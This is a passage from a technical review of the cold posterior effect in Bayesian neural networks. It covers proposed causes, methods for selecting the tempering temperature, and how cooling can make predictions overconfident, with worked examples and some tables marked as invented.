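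*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) found larger differences with Langevin sampling. Noci and colleagues report that heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks and reduced their cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, heavy tails could also remove the effect but improved performance less. Priors with correlated weights improved the convolutional networks without reducing the effect, so a better prior does not always reduce the benefit from cooling.

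Kapoor and colleagues dispute how much this explains. They say the effect in the fully connected networks is about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They also note that heavy-tailed and correlated priors did not remove the effect from convolutional networks trained with augmentation.

### What happens with less data

The prior matters most when data are scarce, because the log-likelihood grows with the number of data points and the log prior does not. Noci and colleagues therefore trained the ResNet-20 on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation. They kept the number of gradient steps the same and used full tempering. The full dataset had shown no cold posterior effect, but the subsets did, and the effect was stronger in the smaller ones. Aitchison's account predicts no such change, because the images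 in a random subset went through the same labelling process as the rest.

They take this as a strong indication that the prior is at fault, but it does not show which feature of the prior is wrong. In the single-image calculation, a uniform prior over class probabilities leaves a classifier underconfident until it has been trained on enough similar images with the same label. A smaller dataset contains fewer similar images, so a prior under which labels are noisy would produce the same pattern as one that favours overcomplicated functions.

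Results on a toy problem favour overcomplicated functions as the explanation. Noci and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters, for which a straight line is the best boundary, and fitted a network with one hidden layer. The cold posterior effect again grew as the number of data points fell. With 32 points, the average prediction had a simpler boundary at T = 0.01 than at T = 1.

Full cooling also narrows the prior, so it favours smaller weights as well as a closer fit. Networks with small weights tend to have smoother boundaries. Partial cooling, which keeps the original prior, might not have simplified the boundary, so repeating the experiment with it would help to separate the effect of the narrower prior from that of the closer fit.

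The evidence from larger problems is mixed. Wenzel and colleagues found that the best temperature fell as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider, which is consistent with a prior that becomes more harmful as weights are added. But when they reduced the training set for their two main networks at T = 1, the ResNet-20 lost performance gradually and its NLL worsened less than under ordinary training, while the CNN-LSTM deteriorated faster than under ordinary training.

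### Underfitting as the common symptom

Yijie Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* that a wrong model produces the effect only if its posterior at T = 1 underfits, meaning that it gives too much probability to networks that fit the training data poorly.

The covariance formula for partial tempering makes this precise. Let p* be the probability that a network gives to the correct label of a held-out example, and let ℓ be its log-likelihood on the training data. The NLL of the averaged prediction is −log E[p*], so its slope at T = 1 is

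d NLL / d(1/T) = −Cov(p*, ℓ) / E[p*] = E[ℓ] − E*[ℓ]

where E* is the average over the posterior after adding the held-out example to the training data. Slight cooling improves held-out predictions on average if learning one more example would also make the posterior fit the existing data better. If learning it would make that fit worse, the posterior has overfitted and slight warming helps.

Suppose the posterior contains two networks with training log-likelihoods of −100 and −110, and the prior favours the second strongly enough to make them equally probable. They assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the correct label of a held-out example, so the averaged probability is 0.75 and the NLL is 0.288. Adding the held-out example to the training data would raise the first network's posterior probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and the average log-likelihood of the original training data from −105 to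 −104. The slope of the held-out NLL with respect to 1/T at T = 1 is the old average minus the new one, which is −1. Partial cooling to 1/T = 1.1 raises the first network's probability to 0.73 and lowers the NLL to 0.199.

If every network in the posterior fitted the training data equally well, ℓ would be constant and the slope would be zero, no matter how wrong the model was. The slope is also zero on average for a correct model. A wrong model can need warming, as Adlam and colleagues found in regression when the assumed noise was too low.

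Underfitting can result from several of the other proposed causes: a likelihood that assumes noisy labels, too little weight on each altered image, and a prior that conflicts with the data. Kapoor and colleagues show the first two in a small classification problem with HMC. The usual likelihood fitted two curved bands of points imperfectly, and adding reflected copies of the points made the fit worse. Either cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 or using the noisy Dirichlet model then gave an almost perfect fit to the training points.

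Identifying underfitting does not show which assumption to change. The formula gives the slope only at T = 1, so it does not determine how far to cool. Estimating the covariance accurately also takes many samples in a large network, because ℓ can differ by hundreds between them.

Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, object to treating the temperature as a simple repair for a wrong prior or likelihood. The single-image calculation gives one reason for caution. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and its labels are always right for half the images and right 80% of the time for the other half. If the network learns about each image separately, partial tempering at T = 1/35 gives a confidence of 80%. This is correct for the unreliable labels but too low for the reliable ones, which need a temperature near zero. A single temperature can improve predictions on average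 without correcting the assumption that all labels are equally noisy.

### The 2026 comparison of priors and inference methods

Cheng and colleagues compared priors and inference methods in the same experiment. Their full tempering sweep ran from T = 1 to T = 10⁻⁷, with three random seeds and no augmentation. It used small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

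The priors tested were Gaussian and the heavier-tailed Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t. For a given dataset and inference method, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped. NLL and calibration differed more between priors in a few cases, such as one particle method on FashionMNIST, but much less than between inference methods.

| Inference method | Response to full cooling |
|---|---|
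| Mean-field variational inference (two algorithms) | clear improvement |
| Laplace approximation | varied with the dataset and measure |
| Particles pushed apart by their weights (two algorithms) | little change |
| Particles pushed apart by their predictions (two algorithms) | slight dependence on temperature |

The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training. Temperature mattered less for the versions that push networks apart by their weights, possibly because networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pushing the predictions apart spreads the networks around the peaks of the posterior, so cooling has more spread to remove.

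Augmentation cannot explain the improvement in the mean-field networks, so their excess variance near the training data is a more plausible cause. The results also help reconcile the earlier experiments, because a model can need little cooling under accurate sampling but a lot under a crude approximation.

The small differences between priors are harder to interpret, because the mean-field Gaussian approximation may hide differences that exact inference would show. A mean-field Gaussian cannot have heavy tails, whatever the prior. Fortuin and colleagues had found that heavy-tailed priors mattered with Langevin sampling but made little difference in a supplementary test with mean-field inference.

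Full tempering also changes the shape of some priors. At T = 0.1, it raises a Cauchy prior, which is proportional to 1/(1 + w²), to the power 10. The result is a rescaled Student-t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which is close to a Gaussian. The colder end of the sweep is therefore a weak test of heavy tails, but this cannot explain why the curves overlap at T = 1.

Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's width and other settings fixed, and did not test correlated priors or priors defined on functions. They recommend choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature before trying other simple priors. That advice fits the methods they tested, but it does not imply that priors are unimportant.

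### Finding the cause in a particular model

The following order starts with checks that need no retraining and removes the best-established causes before the more speculative ones.

1. **Check the actual temperature.** Look for a miscounted dataset, an averaged loss or an augmentation factor in the code. A test on synthetic data from the model itself should favour T = 1 on average.
2. **Measure the direction of the error.** Compare average confidence with accuracy on held-out data at T = 1, in bins as well as overall. If the classifier is not underconfident, any benefit from cooling probably comes from better class choices.
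3. **Compare the training fit.** Underfitting is likely if the sampled networks fit the training data much worse than an ordinarily trained network and the held-out predictions are poor too. With enough samples, the covariance formula can show whether slight partial cooling should help.
4. **Turn off augmentation.** Repeat the run at T = 1 and at one or two colder temperatures. If cooling no longer helps, the treatment of augmented images is the main suspect. Compare the best scores with and without augmentation before giving it up, because a cooled model with augmentation may still be better.
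5. **Change the inference method.** Keep the network, prior and data the same, and compare a mean-field approximation with Langevin sampling or, on a smaller version of the problem, HMC. If only the approximation benefits from cooling, changing the prior is unlikely to be the best remedy.
6. **Check the labels.** Without augmentation, one minus the average probability of the observed label on the training images is the rate at which the model expects new labels to differ. Ask people to relabel a random sample. If the model expects 10% of the labels to change and only 1% do, it is overestimating the label noise, and the noisy Dirichlet model is worth trying.
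7. **Vary the prior and the amount of data.** Use partial tempering so that cooling does not also narrow the prior, and try several prior variances before other shapes. A cold posterior effect that grows on random subsets of the data points towards the prior, but only after the earlier checks have ruled out augmentation and the approximation.

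## Choosing the temperature

Once the likely cause of a calibration problem is known, the choice of temperature has four steps.

1. Decide what the predictions are for, and pick the measure that matches: held-out NLL, interval coverage, accuracy, or closeness to the exact posterior.
2. Choose partial or full tempering.
3. Search for T on validation data, which must be separate from both the training data and the test data.
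4. Fix T and score the model once on untouched test data.

The second step is to choose between partial and full cooling, based on the suspected fault. Partial cooling suits cases where the likelihood gives the data too little weight or the prior shifts the mean in the wrong direction. Full cooling suits a mean-field approximation whose mean is right but whose variance is too large. With a Gaussian prior, both kinds of cooling can produce the same posteriors if the search also covers the prior variance.

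The last step matters because the best of several validation scores is partly luck. If nine temperatures were equally good and their NLLs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest NLL would look about 0.015 better than it is. The bias is usually smaller in practice because scores from a single validation set share much of their error, but removing it requires fresh data.

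### Why the aims disagree

The values in this table are invented. They describe a regression network under partial cooling, with Gaussian errors, a fixed noise variance of 0.09 and the same total variance at every input. The measure of accuracy is mean squared error.

| T | Mean squared error | Total variance | Coverage of 95% intervals | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99% | 0.914 |
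| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.726 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 92% | 0.628 |
| 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.634 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% | 0.718 |

Coverage is correct at T = 0.3, NLL is lowest at T = 0.1 and squared error is lowest at T = 0.03. Cooling to T = 0.3 removes excess variance and improves the mean. Below T = 0.3, the variance is too small relative to the errors, but the mean is still improving, so NLL keeps falling until T = 0.1. Below that, the overconfidence outweighs the improvement in the mean.

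The NLLs at T = 0.1 and T = 0.03 differ by 0.006. With 1,000 validation points, that difference would have a standard error of roughly 0.01, so we could not tell which temperature has the lower NLL. Coverage is better at T = 0.1, which is a good reason to choose it.

Pitas and Arbel, in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, found this kind of disagreement on real images. They fitted Laplace approximations with partial tempering to ten trained networks on each of four datasets. The coldest posterior almost always had the best accuracy, but the temperature with the best NLL was below 1, equal to 1 or above 1, depending on the dataset. On every dataset except FashionMNIST, improving ECE lowered accuracy. Part of the advantage of cold posteriors may come from the approximation. Pitas and Arbel passed the sampled weights through the full network, and samples from a Laplace approximation can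 fit much worse than the trained weights at its centre.

Another aim is to match the exact posterior, which requires having one to compare with. A single temperature may not be enough for this. In the wide linear networks studied in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, the mean and the variance need different temperatures. Statisticians often aim instead to recover the parameters of the true model, and *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) notes that the best model for that purpose may not be the best at prediction. This partly explains why statisticians often recommend warming while deep learning researchers recommend cooling.

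### A logarithmic grid

The simplest search fits a separate posterior at each of several temperatures and keeps the temperature with the best validation score. Spacing the temperatures by equal ratios makes more sense than spacing them by equal differences, because going from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the weight of the data, while going from 1 to 0.99 hardly changes it. Nine values from 10 to 0.001, each about a third of the one before, cover most of the temperatures that accurate samplers need. Mean-field networks may need a lower limit, and Cheng and colleagues went down to 10⁻⁷. If the best score falls at either end of the grid, the grid should be extended in that direction.

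The grid should include temperatures above 1, because a search that only goes down from T = 1 would miss overconfidence already present there. For regression, the mean z² at T = 1 can help choose a starting temperature. A rule based on network width can also help for mean-field inference, but neither replaces the search. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) found, with two networks on small versions of the MNIST digits, that the best temperature depended on both the network and the dataset.

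The main drawback of a temperature grid is the amount of computation, since nine temperatures with three random seeds each require 27 posteriors. But the grid gives the whole curve, which shows whether the minimum is sharp or flat, and the same samples can be scored by every measure without further training.

### Estimating the temperature during training

*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide et al., 2025) avoids most of this computation by treating T as another parameter to learn from the data.

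1. Raise the network's predicted probabilities to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to one. For Gaussian regression, this changes the noise variance from σ² to Tσ².
2. Train the weights and log T together, by gradient descent on the log-likelihood of the training data. Using log T keeps the temperature positive.
3. Stop when the log-likelihood on validation data no longer improves, and keep the value of T.
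4. Sample the fully tempered posterior once, at that temperature.

In regression, the calculation behind the mean z² rule gives the best T for any given weights, with training errors e in place of held-out errors and the assumed noise variance σ² in place of the total variance:

T = (average of e²)/σ²

If the model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the mean squared training error is 0.05, the method sets T to 0.05, which in effect re-estimates the noise. The validation data matter because a network that fits its training points perfectly would drive T to zero. Unlike the mean z² rule, the method leaves out weight uncertainty, so it cannot directly detect a mean-field approximation with too much variance.

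Ng and colleagues compared their estimate with the nine-point grid described above, using Langevin sampling and five runs per setting. The first three datasets are regression tasks from the UCI repository, and their squared errors are in thousandths.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | T = 1 | Estimated T | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, squared error | 106 | 75 | 82 | 76 |
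| Energy, squared error | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Naval, squared error | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 99.05% | 99.28% | 99.38% | 99.32% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation, accuracy | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

The estimate did about as well as grid search on images and slightly worse on the regressions, where grid search had the advantage of choosing T directly by squared error. On the Concrete dataset, no temperature was clearly better than T = 1, given standard errors of 4 to 8. The whole procedure was about four times faster than grid search for the regression networks and eight times faster for the larger classifiers.

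The best temperature for NLL usually depends on whether the noise in the final prediction is tempered as well as the weights, though the mean prediction is the same either way. The estimated T tended to suit tempered noise in the regressions and untempered predictions in the classifiers, so both versions are worth scoring on validation data. The supporting theory covers only Gaussian linear regression with tempered noise, where the method approximately maximises a lower bound on the held-out log-likelihood. The experiments used only Gaussian priors.

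### Searching over the temperature and the prior together

The prior width and the temperature affect each other, and a grid over both is slow because nine values of each make 81 posteriors. In 2021, Laves and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead. This method fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far to predict the score and its uncertainty at untried settings. It then tests the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best score, refits the Gaussian process with the results and repeats.

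One search for the best temperature and prior width used mean-field networks that reconstruct a CT scan from only 45 X-ray projections. It started from four pairs of values and tested up to four more in each round. The best temperature was far below 1, and the prior width had less effect than the temperature. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave similar results, except that the prior width noticeably affected calibration on CIFAR-100.

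Three details limit what we can conclude about temperature from this result. For the scans, the search covered only temperatures from 10⁻¹² to 0.01, so it could not have selected T = 1. It scored each temperature by the accuracy of the reconstruction, which does not reward correct variances, although calibration also improved. Computing that score also requires a scan made from many more projections, which a patient scanned at a low dose does not have. In practice, one would have to tune the temperature on earlier patients and hope that it works for new ones.

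Their formula for the tempered prior also divides the variance by T, whereas full tempering multiplies it by T. Because they searched over the prior width as well, this mostly changes the width they report for each posterior, so their reported widths are not comparable with those in other papers.

### Cross-validation and bootstrap calibration

When data are too scarce for a separate validation set, cross-validation splits them into several parts, holds out each part in turn, and averages the held-out scores at each temperature. With five parts and nine temperatures, for example, this requires computing 45 posteriors. Holding out one point at a time is practical mainly for models with exact formulas.

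The selected temperature can be unstable. McLatchie and colleagues used leave-one-out NLL to choose T for the posterior over a Gaussian's mean in 1,000 simulated datasets. With small samples, the method usually chose one of the two extremes, the prior alone or the single best estimate.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) studied the same problem in linear regression under partial tempering. They compared five rules on 1,000 simulated datasets at each size, up to 5,000 points. The model was correct in half the experiments and lacked an input that affected the outcome in the other half. The table restates their results in terms of T, where n is the number of data points.

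| Selection rule | Correct model | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out squared error | roughly constant | roughly constant |
| SafeBayes | roughly constant | roughly constant |
| Leave-one-out NLL, exact or mean-field | about half at T = 0, the rest growing as n^0.63 | growing about as fast as n |
| Squared error on a 30% test split | about half at T = 0, the rest growing as n^0.63 | about half at T = 0, the rest growing as n^0.61 |

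SafeBayes scores each prediction before adding the next data point. It tries only powers between 0 and 1, so it can warm a posterior but not cool it.

Chance explains much of the mixture of zeros and large values. In linear regression, warming shrinks the estimate towards the prior mean of zero. If the training estimate is larger than the value that best fits the held-out points, some shrinkage helps and the rule picks a high temperature. If it is smaller, any shrinkage hurts and the rule picks T = 0. With plenty of data, each case occurs about half the time.

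The best temperature probably grows with n for a different reason. The missing input adds 1 to the true residual variance, while the model still assumes a noise variance of 1. Raising T can make up the difference by increasing the variance from the weights, but that variance is proportional to T/n, so T must grow with n to keep it from shrinking. Estimating the noise variance would fix the problem without distorting the posterior.

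Ray and colleagues also prove that if the temperature T depends on the data but grows more slowly than n, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with T times the usual variance. This generally fails when T is proportional to n. The posterior mean is as good as the maximum likelihood estimate, to within a negligible fraction of the sampling error, only if T grows more slowly than √n. The growth rates of n^0.61 and n^0.63 are slightly too fast for that. When the selected temperature is a mixture, the limiting posterior is a mixture of a Gaussian and a point mass.

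These guarantees assume a fixed number of parameters and a unique best estimate, so they don't apply to networks with more weights than the data can determine. They also mainly concern warming. For cooling towards zero, they show only that the posterior concentrates on the maximum likelihood estimate.

The five rules also gave different temperatures on real data. On samples of 5,000 from a survey of men's wages, leave-one-out NLL with the exact posterior always gave a temperature of effectively zero, while SafeBayes stayed close to 1. Yet the posterior means hardly varied from sample to sample. Predictions can therefore be stable even when the selected temperature is very unstable, which is a reason to report the whole validation curve.

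A bootstrap can tune T directly for coverage. The algorithm draws many artificial datasets from the original data by sampling with replacement, computes a tempered posterior for each, and checks how often the resulting intervals contain the original estimate. It then adjusts T and repeats until that frequency matches the intervals' stated probability. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) found that this algorithm tended to give better coverage than the alternatives, although no method could overcome the most severe errors in the model. Those intervals were for parameters, but Wu and Martin later developed a version for predictions. With 200 artificial datasets and ten adjustments, the algorithm needs 2,000 posteriors. That is far too many for a large network, so the practical substitute is to measure coverage on validation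 data at each temperature in a grid.

### Why temperature matters less in large samples

The stable predictions in the wage data fit the result by McLatchie and colleagues that temperature hardly affects predictions once the posterior has concentrated. They bound the difference between the tempered prediction and the prediction from the single best estimate. The bound depends on how tightly the posterior has concentrated and how close the estimate is to its limit. Temperature affects it only through a term that shrinks exponentially in n/T. The result has three conditions:

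- The range of temperatures excludes zero and infinity, although T may grow if it does so more slowly than n.
- A small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the predicted distribution.
- The posterior and the estimate both concentrate around one best setting of the parameters.

The model does not have to be correct, so the result also covers the wrong noise models that tempering the weights cannot repair.

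Using T = 0 can still produce an infinite NLL. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6 but doesn't occur in the first three trials, which happens 6.4% of the time. The maximum likelihood estimate of its probability, which is the estimate at T = 0, is then zero, and the NLL becomes infinite as soon as the event occurs. Any positive temperature, with an ordinary prior, avoids this.

Overparameterised networks break the third condition, because many different weight settings fit the data equally well. Linear regression shows how the effect of cooling depends on the number of weights, P. When the n data points determine every weight well, the average variance from the weights at the training inputs is about Tσ²P/n, where σ² is the noise variance. With 10 weights and 10,000 points, that is 0.1% of the noise variance at T = 1, and cooling to T = 0.1 lowers the total variance by less than 0.1%.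 With 5,000 weights, it is half the noise variance, and the same cooling lowers the total by 30%.

A formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models without a unique best setting, suggests that the result might still reach networks in the limit. Ng and colleagues give it in terms of the expected held-out NLL:

NLL ≈ lowest possible NLL + [T(λ − ν) + ν]/n

Here λ depends on the model, the data source and the prior, while ν also depends on T. For a correct model with d well-determined parameters, λ = ν = d/2, so the excess is d/(2n) at every temperature. In the Gaussian example with 100 points, this gives the loss of about 0.005 found earlier. For neural networks, λ and ν are generally unknown. Estimating ν at different temperatures requires sampling at each one, which takes at least as much computation as a grid search over temperatures.

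Because the excess is divided by n, temperature should also stop mattering for a fixed network as n grows. But modern networks are usually far from that limit. With 50,000 augmented CIFAR-10 images, switching from T = 1 to the best temperature still changed accuracy by more than four percentage points.

### Rescaling finished predictions

Rescaling the posterior's predictions takes less computation than tempering the posterior itself, because it requires no new posterior samples. For a classifier, temperature scaling raises the final class probabilities to the power 1/S and rescales them to sum to one, with S chosen to minimize validation NLL. For regression, the adjustment multiplies the predictive variance by a constant.

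Cooling the posterior can change the predicted class. Suppose three sampled networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.2. Their average is 0.43, so the prediction is "no". If the first two fit the training data better, cooling might raise their combined weight from two thirds to 0.9. The average would then be 0.515, and the prediction would change to "yes". Rescaling the original average with S = 0.5 instead gives 0.37, a more confident "no", and no value of S can move it past one half.

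At a second input, all three networks predict 0.43. Cooling leaves the average at 0.43 because the networks agree, but rescaling again gives 0.37. Posterior tempering changes how much weight each network gets in the average, so its effect at each input depends on how much their predictions differ there. Rescaling uses only the averaged prediction, so inputs with the same average get the same result, and the most probable class never changes.

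Keren and colleagues developed a rescaling method for regression networks that assign probabilities to ranges of the outcome. For 95% intervals, a binary search adjusts the softmax temperature until the intervals contain 95% of the validation outcomes, to within 0.1 percentage points. 80% intervals require a separate search, which may give a different temperature. The method targets coverage directly, but the adjusted predictions need not form one consistent distribution.

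Rescaling, which fits only the temperature T after the weights are trained and fixed, is a poor way to choose the posterior temperature. Ng and colleagues tried it and found that learning T and the weights together was key to choosing a good posterior temperature.

Rescaling each model's predictions with its own best softmax temperature makes comparisons fairer. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that log-likelihoods are comparable only after this correction, which removed much of the advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks. The same test works for posterior temperatures. If the NLL curve is flat after rescaling at every T, cooling was only correcting the stated confidence, and rescaling the predictions at T = 1 would have been enough.

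In the invented regression grid, the NLL still varies with temperature after the variance is rescaled to match the squared error at each temperature. From warmest to coldest, the NLLs are 0.82, 0.73, 0.61, 0.56 and 0.59. The best temperature moves from 0.1 to 0.03, where the mean is most accurate, and multiplying the variance there by 1.64 restores 95% coverage. If both the temperature and the variance scale can be adjusted, it therefore makes sense to choose T by the NLL after rescaling, fitting the rescaling factor on one part of the validation data and comparing temperatures on another.

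## When cooling makes predictions overconfident

Cooling helps while predictive variance is too large for the size of the errors. Once the variance matches the errors, cooling further makes the predictions overconfident. The table lists five situations in which this happens early or does the most harm.

| Situation | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model was already calibrated at T = 1 | Coverage falls below its target as T drops | Measure coverage and mean z² at T = 1 |
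| The assumed noise is too low | Mean z² is above 1 before any cooling | Repeat some measurements, or relabel some examples |
| The data are few | Stated variance falls much faster than held-out error | Refit on resampled training sets and compare the spread of the mean predictions with the stated variance |
| Test inputs differ from the training inputs | Calibration is good on ordinary test data and poor on unusual inputs | Score a shifted test set separately |
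| T is so low that the samples nearly coincide | Averaging many samples predicts no better than using one | Compare the NLL of one sample with that of the average |

### Cooling a model that was calibrated

The more of a calibrated model's predictive variance comes from the weights, the more overconfident cooling makes it. The next table gives the coverage of 95% intervals after full cooling (T → 0) for a regression model calibrated at T = 1. These values hold if the errors are Gaussian and cooling multiplies the variance from the weights by T without changing the mean or the noise variance.

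| Share of variance from the weights | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 46% | 16% |
| 50% | 91% | 85% | 84% |
| 10% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the weight variance at T = 0.01 is a hundred times too small, yet coverage drops by little more than one percentage point. With 1,000 test points, coverage has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a test could easily miss the drop. Understating the weight variance may not matter for predicting noisy outcomes, but it matters a great deal if someone uses that variance alone, for example to decide where to collect more data.

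Cooling is more likely to make predictions overconfident on small datasets, where more of the predictive variance comes from uncertainty about the function. For example, if a model with a flat prior estimates the mean of n observations with a noise variance of 1, its prediction of the next observation has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n, but its predictive variance after cooling is 1 + T/n. With two observations and T = 0.1, the expected squared error is 1.5 and the predictive variance is 1.05, so 95% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. With 100 observations at the same temperature, they cover 94.9%.

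If the assumed noise is too low, the model is overconfident before any cooling and needs a temperature above 1, as in the Gaussian process experiment by Adlam and colleagues. The equivalent fault in a classifier is treating the labels as more reliable than they are. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* reports that the confidence of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 depended mostly on the temperature and hardly at all on the width of the Gaussian prior. A cold posterior could be 99% confident even when networks drawn from its prior were about 10% confident, the lowest possible value with ten classes.

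Such confidence may suit clean labels, but if a random 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, no classifier can agree with more than 90% of new labels on average. A classifier that always chooses the right class then has an NLL of 0.33 at 90% confidence and 0.47 at 99% confidence.

### Smaller error bars around the wrong function

Cooling can also make a network more certain of a function that does not fit the training data. In *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020) tried to make mean-field networks follow rapidly varying functions by counting the likelihood 1, 4 and 16 times, which is partial tempering at T = 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 (they use T for the count itself). They fitted five toy datasets with one input and drew error bars from the standard deviation of the sampled networks' mean predictions, excluding observation noise.

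Counting the data more often made the error bars smaller. It also improved the fit on two of the datasets, but the networks still failed on a third, called Wiggle. That dataset has 300 noisy points from the function

sin(πx) + 0.2 cos(4πx) − 0.3x

A network that learned only the downward trend, −0.3x, would miss both waves. Its mean squared error against the true function would be about 0.52 over a wide range of inputs, and shrinking its error bars would not reduce that error.

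The network was large enough to fit Wiggle, since ensembles of 20 ordinary networks with the same basic architecture fitted it well. Their error bars also widened where the data became sparse. When a model fits the training points poorly, the approximation and the optimiser should therefore be checked before the temperature is lowered. This failure is easy to detect because the residuals on the training data are much larger than the noise.

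Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason to check calibration before cooling for accuracy. Antorán and colleagues trained five methods on two million flight delays and tested them on the next 100,000. Their tail calibration error measures how far the shares of outcomes in the lowest and highest tenths of the predicted distribution are from 10%. Untempered mean-field networks had the lowest tail calibration error, 0.068, compared with 0.084 to 0.096 for the other methods. But they had the largest root mean squared error, 36.7 compared with 34.3 to 34.7. Cooling might have improved the mean, but there was little excess uncertainty in the tails to remove.

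### Temperatures close to zero

The most direct evidence that predictive variance collapses under cooling comes from autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. In *Model Selection for Bayesian Autoencoders*, Tran, Michiardi and colleagues (2021) found that average predictive variance on test images fell quickly as the temperature dropped. They used partial tempering on MNIST digits, a standard Gaussian prior, and 32 networks from a Langevin-type sampler.

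Test log-likelihood was best at T = 0.1, so some cooling helped. At T = 10⁻⁵, the samples clustered too tightly around the maximum likelihood weights. The training set for this prior had only 300 images, which count as 30 million at that temperature. Even at T = 0.005, they carry the same weight as the 60,000 images in the full MNIST training set. Under partial tempering, cooling as extreme as T = 10⁻⁵ makes the mean follow the peculiarities of a few images and removes the variance that should indicate this.

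Tran and colleagues recommend changing the prior instead of cooling the posterior. They tuned the mean and variance of the prior in each layer until the outputs of untrained networks resembled real images. With that prior, T = 1 gave the best test log-likelihood, and predictive variance stayed roughly constant however many images they used for the tuning. The log-likelihood result is the stronger evidence that the new prior removed the need for cooling, because a stable variance can still be wrong and the plot does not compare it with reconstruction errors.

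### One optimum or several

Very cold samples can still give different predictions, because Langevin runs from different starting points can end at different optima and behave like a deep ensemble. A Laplace approximation has only one centre, so it shrinks to a single network under full cooling. A Gaussian mean-field approximation does the same if it settles on one optimum.

Suppose three optima predict 7, 10 and 13 at some input, and the predictions sampled around each one have a variance of 4. The variance between the optima is 6, so the total variance is 10. Cooling to T = 0.01 reduces the variance around each optimum to about 0.04. Three runs that end at different optima still have a total variance of about 6.04, while a single run has a variance of about 0.04.

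Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC chains using R̂, a standard statistic that measures the variance pooled over several chains against the average variance within one chain. A value near 1 means that each chain covers the same range as all of them together. At T = 1, R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, so one long chain captured most of the disagreement. In the example with three optima, the pooled variance after cooling is about 150 times the variance within a run, so relying on one run would badly underestimate the uncertainty.

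As T approaches 0, the exact tempered posterior concentrates on its highest peak, because a difference of 5 in log posterior density at T = 1 becomes 500 at T = 0.01. Separate runs keep the other optima only because each run cannot leave the optimum it reached. A better sampler could therefore give more overconfident predictions at the same temperature.

This disagreement can be valuable away from the training data. Antorán and colleagues also tested regression networks on "gap" splits, which leave a region of the input space out of training. On the Naval dataset, a single network and an ensemble of five had similar root mean squared errors on the gaps, 0.020 and 0.018, but their average NLLs were 60.5 and 4.6. On ordinary splits, the NLLs were close, at −4.8 and −5.1. The gap NLLs varied widely across splits, with standard deviations of 53 and 7. Neither model was a tempered posterior, but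 a posterior that has collapsed to one network risks the same overconfidence.

### Cooling under distribution shift

Izmailov and colleagues found that the full posterior at T = 1 did not perform best on unfamiliar inputs. They took networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted copies, with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

| Method at T = 1, or ordinary training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
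|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling without momentum | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC, which sampled the posterior most accurately, classified clean images best and corrupted ones worst. A follow-up experiment used a smaller network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and added Gaussian noise to the test images. All the methods did about equally well without noise, but as the noise grew, HMC at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than ordinary training. At a noise standard deviation of 3, an ordinarily trained network was right nearly 60% of the time and an individual HMC sample only about 20%.

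Full cooling to T = 0.001 closed the gap. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the individual networks. At T = 1, each sample fits the training data worse than a trained network does, and averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Changing the width of the prior at T = 1 did not close the gap. They expected cooling to help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images too, but did not test this.

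Cooling may also cause overconfidence through inputs that never vary in training. Pixels near the border of MNIST digits are almost always black, so the data don't constrain the weights attached to them. Suppose 100 such pixels feed a hidden unit through weights with a prior variance of 0.01. Noise in those pixels with a standard deviation of 3 then adds a variance of 100 × 9 × 0.01 = 9 to the unit's input. Full cooling to T = 0.001 reduces this to 0.009. Partial cooling would leave it at 9, because the prior alone determines those weights. Repeating the experiment with partial cooling would help to separate this mechanism from the quality of the fit.

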